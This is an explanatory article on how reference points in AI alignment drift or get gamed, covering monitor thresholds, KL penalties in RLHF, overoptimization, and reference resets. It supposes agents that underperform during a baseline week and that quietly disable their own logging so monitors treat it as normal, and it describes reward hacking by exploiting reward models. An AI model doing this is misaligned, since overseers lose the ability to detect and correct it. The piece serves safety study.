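# Moving reference points in AI alignment methods and how they drift or get gamed

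## What a reference point does and how it can fail

Many methods for keeping AI systems safe work by comparison. A developer penalizes a model in training for straying from an earlier copy of itself, or a company defends a release by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from models already on the market. Monitors, the programs that watch an AI agent's actions and raise alarms, can also work this way. Suppose an operator tells a monitor to flag the strangest 1% of an agent's actions each day. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the monitor flags 100. If the agent does nothing wrong that day, all 100 alarms are false. If it misbehaves 2,000 times, the monitor still flags only 100 actions and misses at least 1,900 bad ones. The monitor ranks each action against the rest of that day's actions, so its standard loosens when more of them are bad.

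The operator could instead have taken a sample of actions that people had checked and found harmless, and fixed the threshold at the strangeness score that only 1% of them exceeded. The sample is the monitor's calibration set, and the 1% is now a false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. With this threshold, the bad day can produce about 2,000 alarms instead of 100. Both monitors can be described as flagging 1%, but they take that percentage of different sets of actions.

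A reference point, which some literatures call a baseline, is whatever a method compares a system's behaviour or risk with. It can be fixed, like a frozen copy of a model or a dated written standard. It can be scheduled, so that it changes when people decide to change it, for instance at a yearly review of alarm thresholds. Or it can be self-updating, so that it changes by calculation from recent data without anyone deciding anything, as in a monitor that ranks each day's actions against one another. These labels can mislead. If engineers retrain a model every month, an unchanged threshold on its strangeness scores in effect moves every month. An anchor, something the system under test cannot influence, keeps a reference point in place.

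### Erosion, manipulation, renormalization and staleness

Erosion is the total effect of many small moves of a reference point, each of which somebody accepted. For example, a rule might let a developer release any new version whose measured risk is less than 2% above the previous version's. Every release can pass honestly, yet the rule permits about 2.7 times the starting risk after 50 versions (1.02 to the power 50) and about 7.2 times after 100. If the 2% limit were instead measured from the first version, it would cap the risk of every later version at 2% above the first version's. The two rules are identical at the first update, when the previous version is also the first, and only diverge later.

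In medicine, this problem is called bio-creep. It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a small margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can be accepted and then become the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives a hypothetical chain of four trials, each using the treatment accepted in the previous one as its comparator, in which the new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. Poorly run trials speed up this decline because they can make a worse treatment look equal to its comparator. If a tenth of the participants cross over to the other group's treatment, for example, the groups look more alike, and the chance of accepting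 an inferior drug can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 8–10%.

Manipulation occurs when the party being measured changes the reference point to its own advantage. If an operator bases an agent's expected speed on a trial week, working slowly that week gives the agent an easier standard afterwards. A single change can be enough, and the agent doesn't need a plan. Training that rewards an agent for doing well relative to a baseline can reinforce any behavior that shifts the baseline in the agent's favor, even if the agent doesn't represent the baseline.

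Renormalization happens when bad behaviour enters the data that define normal, so that it no longer stands out. Suppose an agent starts switching off its own logging in one task out of 200, and nobody notices. A month later, an engineer refits the monitor on that month's records, in which switching off logging is an ordinary event. Erosion happens through a series of approvals, but renormalization can happen without any, because new data are included by default.

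A fixed reference point can also fail, despite these reasons for keeping it fixed, because conditions can change until comparisons with it are no longer very informative. A monitor calibrated on casual chat may flag nearly everything once customers start using the same model to write code, and reviewers who get thousands of false alarms a day stop reading them.

The placebo in migraine prevention trials is a fixed reference point that has become harder to justify. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue that these trials should largely stop relying on it, because effective preventives now exist and a typical trial leaves its placebo group without one for 12 to 24 weeks. They acknowledge that removing it has risks. Migraine comes and goes, and about a fifth of patients on placebo improve by half or more, so without a placebo group, a useless new drug can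 look as good as an established one that happens to work badly in that trial. Dropping the placebo could also allow bio-creep, in which successive drugs are each slightly worse than the one they were tested against. They consider this risk real in migraine prevention, but they infer it from how the trials compare drugs and do not name a case where it happened. They propose testing new drugs against current ones, with a short placebo arm where needed, and using the older drug's original placebo-controlled results to set how much worse a new drug may be. The comparison drug can then change as treatments improve, while the original placebo results remain a check on how far the standard has moved.

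### Older accounts of the same failures

In a one-page 1995 essay titled *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how a baseline erodes across generations. Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks and species of its own early career as the baseline and measures change from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new baseline. Each scientist may correctly measure the decline over a working lifetime, but the earlier baseline is lost when the next generation takes over. Pauly wanted the field to treat old anecdotes as data, and offered one about a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The essay offers an argument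 and illustrations rather than measurements, but it named a problem that people in many other fields recognized.

The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of its booster rockets, failed. Vaughan later worked on the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia. According to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). That chapter says the shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the seals, and any erosion violated the specification. When erosion first appeared, engineers analysed the damage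 and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the flights went on. After that, similar damage counted as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted, and worse damage counted as evidence of a safety margin if the shuttle came home. The chapter compares the body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband". Foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle was reclassified in the same way in the years before the Columbia accident.

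Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan went looking for managers who had broken the rules, but found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and followed it. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the earlier warnings had so little force. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some damage was so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely, and some was so common that it looked like ordinary operation. The formal review before each launch did not correct the drift, because the reviewers depended on the same project groups for their analysis. Although the original specification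 gave NASA a fixed reference point throughout, in practice the reviews compared each flight with earlier flights.

The economists' version, the ratchet effect, is about manipulation. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) traces it to studies of Soviet planning in the 1950s. A factory that met its target got a higher one for later years, so its manager had a reason not to do too well. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls setting targets from past performance "an almost universal feature of economic planning". *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) separates two temptations. A manager can understate what the factory can produce, or actually produce less, to keep the next quota down. A Soviet reform of the 1970s dealt with understatement by letting the factory choose its own target and tying the bonus to that choice. The reform reduced the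 temptation to hold back but didn't remove it, by lengthening the time between a factory's performance and the targets planners based on it.

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) attribute the difficulty to the planner's inability to commit. In their model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods, does not know whether the firm is productive, and cannot promise to ignore what it learns in the first period. A productive firm that performs well reveals that it is productive and faces harsher terms in the second period, so it may imitate an unproductive one. To prevent this, the planner may have to pay a higher bonus per unit in the first period than that period alone would justify.

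It is less clear how often people hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments, but they nearly vanished once firms or workers had to compete. *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence* draws on nine annual surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019. Targets rose after good years, but managers who had done well rated their next target as easier, which is the reverse of what the ratchet effect predicts. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the model of Freixas and colleagues. So a target that follows performance lets the measured party influence it by holding back, but whether they benefit from doing so depends on how the other side will use the result.

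### Policies, reward models and KL divergence

Some of the most exact reference points in AI come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation the system faces, here the current temperature. An action is something it can do, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as always turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random, and over many attempts it learns a policy that earns more reward.

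With a language model, the policy is the model itself. The state is the prompt that a user writes, and developers usually treat the whole answer as a single action. No instrument measures how good an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgements. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They ask people which of several answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and optimizing it far enough can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. To guard against this, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was when this last stage of training began.

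For such a penalty developers need a number for how far apart two policies are, and the usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output x, Q(x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every output. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

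A reference model might answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, while the new model does so 90% of the time after training. The KL divergence of the new model from the reference is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With the two models swapped, it is 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergences of successive steps also don't add up to the overall divergence. If the model moves from 50% to 90% in four stages, through 60%, 70% and 80%, and a developer measures each stage only against the one before, the four readings are between 0.02 and 0.04 nats and total about 0.10, less than a third of the divergence from the original.

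## The fixed reference model in the KL penalty

In RLHF, developers train a model to score highly with the reward model while staying close to the reference model. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the policy's replies y. The second is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a positive number β that the developers choose. A larger β penalizes any departure from the reference more heavily. The reference is usually frozen for the whole run, though some developers replace it partway through or drop the penalty.

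The best policy has an exact formula. Take a single prompt and treat the probability π(y) of each reply as an unknown. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every reply. So

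$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation of the optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring of the replies to which the reference model assigns nonzero probability. Real training only approximates the optimum.

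The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which was trained first to predict text and then on examples of good answers. Staying near it helps preserve its fluency and its ability to follow instructions. It also keeps replies close to the kind the reward model scores most reliably, because the reward model is typically trained on people's comparisons of replies from this model or one like it. Other references are possible. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) points out that PPO, the standard training algorithm for RLHF, originally compared each policy with the one just before it.

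Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one good and one bad. The reference model gives the bad reply 1% of the time, the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point higher than the good one, and the penalty coefficient β is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad reply by e, or about 2.72, which raises its probability from 1% to about 2.7%. Raising it to 60% would add only 0.59 to the average reward but would bring the KL penalty to 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09 nats. The penalty keeps the error's effect small because the error is only as large as β. If the reward model scored the bad reply 5 points higher, the optimal policy would give it 60% of the time.

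### What a measure of distance leaves out

KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so raising a harmless reply from 1% to 60% adds the same 2.09 nats as raising a dangerous one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observe that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL. One view in a LessWrong forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, is that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It would then keep the text natural but hardly restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it fits the mathematics, since a change of plan may require only a few unlikely words.

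The trained model also inherits the reference's faults. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives that, at the optimum, the change in any behaviour's frequency equals the covariance between that behaviour and exp(reward/β) across the reference model's replies, divided by Z. If flattery is unrelated to reward, the covariance is zero and the trained model flatters as often as the reference did. Flattery may remain common even if the reward model penalises it. Suppose the reference flatters in 90% of its replies and the reward model scores those replies 1 point lower than the rest. With β at 1, the optimum still flatters 77% of the time.

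The penalty also makes it hard to teach a model something that the reference almost never does, even when that behaviour is useful. A reply with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, because any policy that used it would incur an infinite penalty. If the reference gives a reply a one-in-a-million chance and its reward is 5 points higher than that of every other reply, the optimal policy with β = 1 still produces it only about 1.5 times in 10,000. The same effect protects people when the rare behaviour is harmful.

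Cha and Cho call the second case a low-recall trap. The model seldom produces the behaviour, so training has few chances to reward it, and when the behaviour does appear, the penalty can outweigh the reward. They focus mainly on distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one and the small model tends to lose rare behaviours. In their toy experiment, the true distribution has eight clusters, and the larger model captures six of them while the distilled model captures only three or four. They then tested SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and found that aligning a model after distillation gave substantially lower reward than aligning it first.

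The penalty for dropping a common behaviour can be small. If a policy drops a reply that the reference gave 10% of the time and rescales the rest, the KL divergence is only about 0.11 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this direction of the KL divergence penalizes replies that are unlikely under the reference, but not the absence of good ones. In its experiments, which used the best model so far as the reference, a β of 1 kept training stable only by holding the policy too close to the reference to improve. Swapping the two distributions would make the penalty for dropping a reply infinite, but according to Cha and Cho, developers rarely do this at scale because training becomes unstable.

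### How far a policy can move before quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Asking people to judge replies at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. When they optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They called this pattern overoptimization.

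Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, so the whole gain is gone by about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline milder. Because the gold model defined quality, the experiment left out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want.

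Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores at a given distance. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing from even 60,000 replies moved the policy only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning used much more KL for a similar amount of optimization. So a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

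Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, but still compare the policy with a reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 judged the quality of the replies. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer replies did not eliminate overoptimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, supports limiting how hard a system optimizes. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy carrying that much improves on present performance if a KL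 penalty restrains the agent enough.

### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

Overoptimization happens far from the reference, which suggests that staying close might be enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some kinds of reward error it isn't. They treat the proxy reward as the true value of a reply plus an error, and they need three premises:

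- Under the reference model, the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.
- The true value is light-tailed, so that extremely good replies are much rarer than extreme errors.
- The score depends only on the finished text, and apart from the model's own choices of words nothing random happens while it writes. Ordinary RLHF meets this condition.

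However high the target reward and however small the KL budget, some policy therefore reaches that reward within that budget. Because the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is close to zero cannot be much better than the reference, so practically all of its extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

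When the reference model's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally getting enormous scores. Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. Getting scores above a million in one reply out of 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), either strategy requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

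Light-tailed errors allow a better guarantee, because a small KL divergence then permits only a small change in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

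Their evidence on the tails of real reward distributions comes from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 16,000 texts from a chat model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, but one case was ambiguous. The best string from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and future reward models could behave differently.

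The theorem proves that bad policies close to the reference exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence will grow during training. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but this may make the reward wrong in a new way. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about huge losses. In the forum discussion *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a commenter asked why errors should have heavier tails than true value, and argued that almost any outcome is possible unless the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues need the difference in tails to conclude that the extra reward is worthless, but not to prove that a policy can get a huge proxy reward while staying close to the reference.

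A 2026 reply keeps the fixed reference but changes the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x \frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, but larger values of α penalize large increases in probability more heavily. In the 1/t³ example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats when the gain comes from scores above 1,000 and 18.4 when it comes from scores above a million, so moving the gain into rarer events no longer reduces the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward. Their theorem assumes tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some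 positive θ, which includes some heavy tails but not 1/t³.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Common open reward models look light-tailed, so they made the tails heavy by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties it levelled off. In a second test, the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that exploit a reward model. This time the attack itself produced the heavy tails, and the pattern was similar. Both tests kept β at 1, and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty, which may account for part of the improvement.

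### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

The heavy-tail result concerns errors in the reward, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found a weakness in the reference model in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers would like an AI system to stay close to the behaviour of people they trust, but their reference model only predicts what such people would do. A good predictor gives a reasonable probability to everything those people do, but it can also give some probability to things they never do. If it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to an action that a trusted person would never take, a policy identical to the predictor has zero KL divergence from the predictor but infinite KL divergence from that person's behaviour.

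The argument has four premises. A careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out many actions that the person it imitates would never take. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them much more likely. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, meaning that a short program can describe them. Finally, an imitator that prefers simple explanations should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

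Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. For every hypothesis about the trusted person, the predictor also includes a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, then pursues maximum reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so the variant has less weight only because its program is longer. Once such an event occurs, an agent can follow the reward-seeking variant and incur only a limited, one-off KL penalty. The limit depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the reward and the event, and does not depend on how safely the trusted person behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, which it does extraordinarily slowly.

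This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is harmful and the agent can work out how to get it. The predictor is also impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral model wrote the student's part and served as the reference. They gave the agent a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of choosing β.

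The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score, so a long exchange of silences scored well. Most of the KL divergence came early, because the reference model itself predicts more silence once a conversation contains several silences. A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep ignoring students in even that share of real conversations. As a judge, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, so a low KL divergence per word gives little reassurance. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unhumanlike behaviour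 with little KL divergence. It does not test the premise that near-maximal reward is simple in general, and the behaviour it produced was far from catastrophic.

Changing the divergence would not obviously fix the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, does worse even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted person, because the only actions it makes more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested that strange behaviour with a low KL divergence might look strange in a summary, which would give developers another place to apply a penalty, but said that this would need testing.

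As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is in the set, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for large language models. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and they acknowledge that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit what a superhuman system achieves.

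### Several reference models at once

Developers can also penalize distance from several existing models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that using a single reference offers a narrow range of knowledge and style, ties training to one model's quirks and leaves the variety of other available models unused. The objective it studies replaces the single penalty with a weighted average of the KL divergences from all the references.

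The optimum has the same form as before, with one combined reference in place of the single reference model. The combined reference gives each reply a probability equal to the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The optimum keeps its form because the policy's average KL divergence from the references equals its KL divergence from the combined reference, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Le and colleagues had proposed an approximation in 2024 that uses a weighted harmonic mean instead.

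The difference can be large. Suppose one reference gives the bad reply 1% of the time, another gives it 25% of the time, and the two have equal weight. The exact combined reference gives it about 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% under the approximation and 13% for a simple average. The geometric mean stays closer to the lower figure, and if either model gives a reply zero probability, so does the combination. This resembles a weaker form of the pessimistic imitator, since a reference that rarely gives a bad reply can lower its combined probability even when the other reference gives it often. For the same reason, adding a model with a rare useful skill helps little if the other references almost never show that skill. Combining references also doesn't remove a fault they all share. If both give the bad reply 1% of the time, the combined reference does too.

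## Replacing the reference model during training

A fixed reference model restricts a policy more as training goes on. At the start the two are the same model, so the KL penalty is zero. Every change then adds to the divergence, including the changes developers want. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, until it cancels the reward and learning stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on maths, coding, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The paper reports that late in training the KL term can dominate the quantity being optimized, and the updates to the model shrink.

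They responded with a hard reset. They replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero, and cleared the optimizer's running record of past updates. They did this when validation scores fell or stopped improving, over a sequence of eight runs. The first run ended with a sharp drop on competitive programming problems. The second began from a reset with the same settings, and the scores rose again. Because every reset also cleared the optimizer, and most later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more replies per prompt, it is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed.

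A reference can also move continuously. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, added both kinds of update to DPO and two similar methods, and called the DPO version TR-DPO, for "trust region". The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft version averages the two models' parameters θ after every step:

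$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Setting α to 0 keeps the reference fixed. In many of the experiments α was 0.6, which changes the reference quickly. After five updates, the first model's share of the average falls to about 1% (0.4⁵).

With GPT-4 as the judge, the results mostly favoured moving the reference. Hard updates gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a length-corrected win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of chat assistants, compared with 18.2% for DPO. On summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, hard updates beat ordinary DPO in 49.4% of comparisons and lost in 41.0%, but soft updates lost more often than they won. At the same KL divergence from the original model, replies from the moving-reference versions generally scored higher, and their quality began to fall later.

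In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) used a trailing average of the policy as the reference model in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on olympiad maths problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one dataset. They also changed how they estimate the KL divergence, so the moving reference accounts for only part of those gains. Their analysis shows that if the reward keeps pushing the policy in the same direction, the gap between the policy and the average settles at a constant size and the penalty stops growing. The penalty then limits only how fast the policy moves, whereas a fixed reference would limit how far it can go.

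Some developers drop the penalty altogether, particularly when a program can check the answers. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams did so for their open models, while the Kimi K2 team kept the penalty.

### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose developers train a policy all the way to its optimum, make the result the new reference, and repeat with the same reward model and the same β. Let π₀ be the first reference and πₙ the policy after n rounds. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so

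$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{n-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{n-2}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\cdots\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/n}\right)$$

The rescaling constants are the same for every reply, so they combine into one constant. The last expression is the optimum of a single run against the first reference with a penalty of β/n. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same optimum as one run at β = 0.1. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent contains the sum of the rewards instead of n times one reward.

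In practice, training rounds stop before reaching the optimum. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) equates the sequence of exactly solved rounds with a known algorithm, policy mirror descent, and treats the incomplete optimization in each round as drift from that sequence. The formula therefore indicates where resets lead but does not predict the course of any particular run.

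In the earlier example with two possible replies, a 1-point error in the reward model raised the bad reply from 1% to 2.7% in one round with β at 1. Further rounds, each against the result of the last, give:

| Round | Bad reply | KL from that round's reference | KL from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
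| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

No round moves the policy more than about 0.12 nats from that round's reference, and the five distances add up to only 0.31 nats. Yet the policy ends 2.09 nats from the first model and gives the bad reply most of the time. The reward model's error stays at 1 point throughout. This fits the exact sense of erosion, since each round passes a test that would have blocked the same total change made in one step.

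The same arithmetic is the best argument for resets. If the earlier one-in-a-million reply is useful, its probability rises to about 0.015% after one round, 2.2% after a second and 77% after a third. Resets amplify whatever the reward model scores highly, so their value depends on whether its scores are accurate.

### Where resets helped

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of resets with a fixed penalty. The first task was TL;DR, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The researchers used it to label the data for a smaller reward model and to measure how often the trained policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

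They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each reply against the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. They reset the reference every 200 steps in most experiments, and tuned β separately for each method. The second task, AlpacaFarm, covers general instructions, and there a small commercial model, GPT-4.1 Nano, both supplied the preferences and judged the results. The figures are win rates:

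| Task and model | Before RL | Fixed KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | – |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | – |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | – |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
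| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

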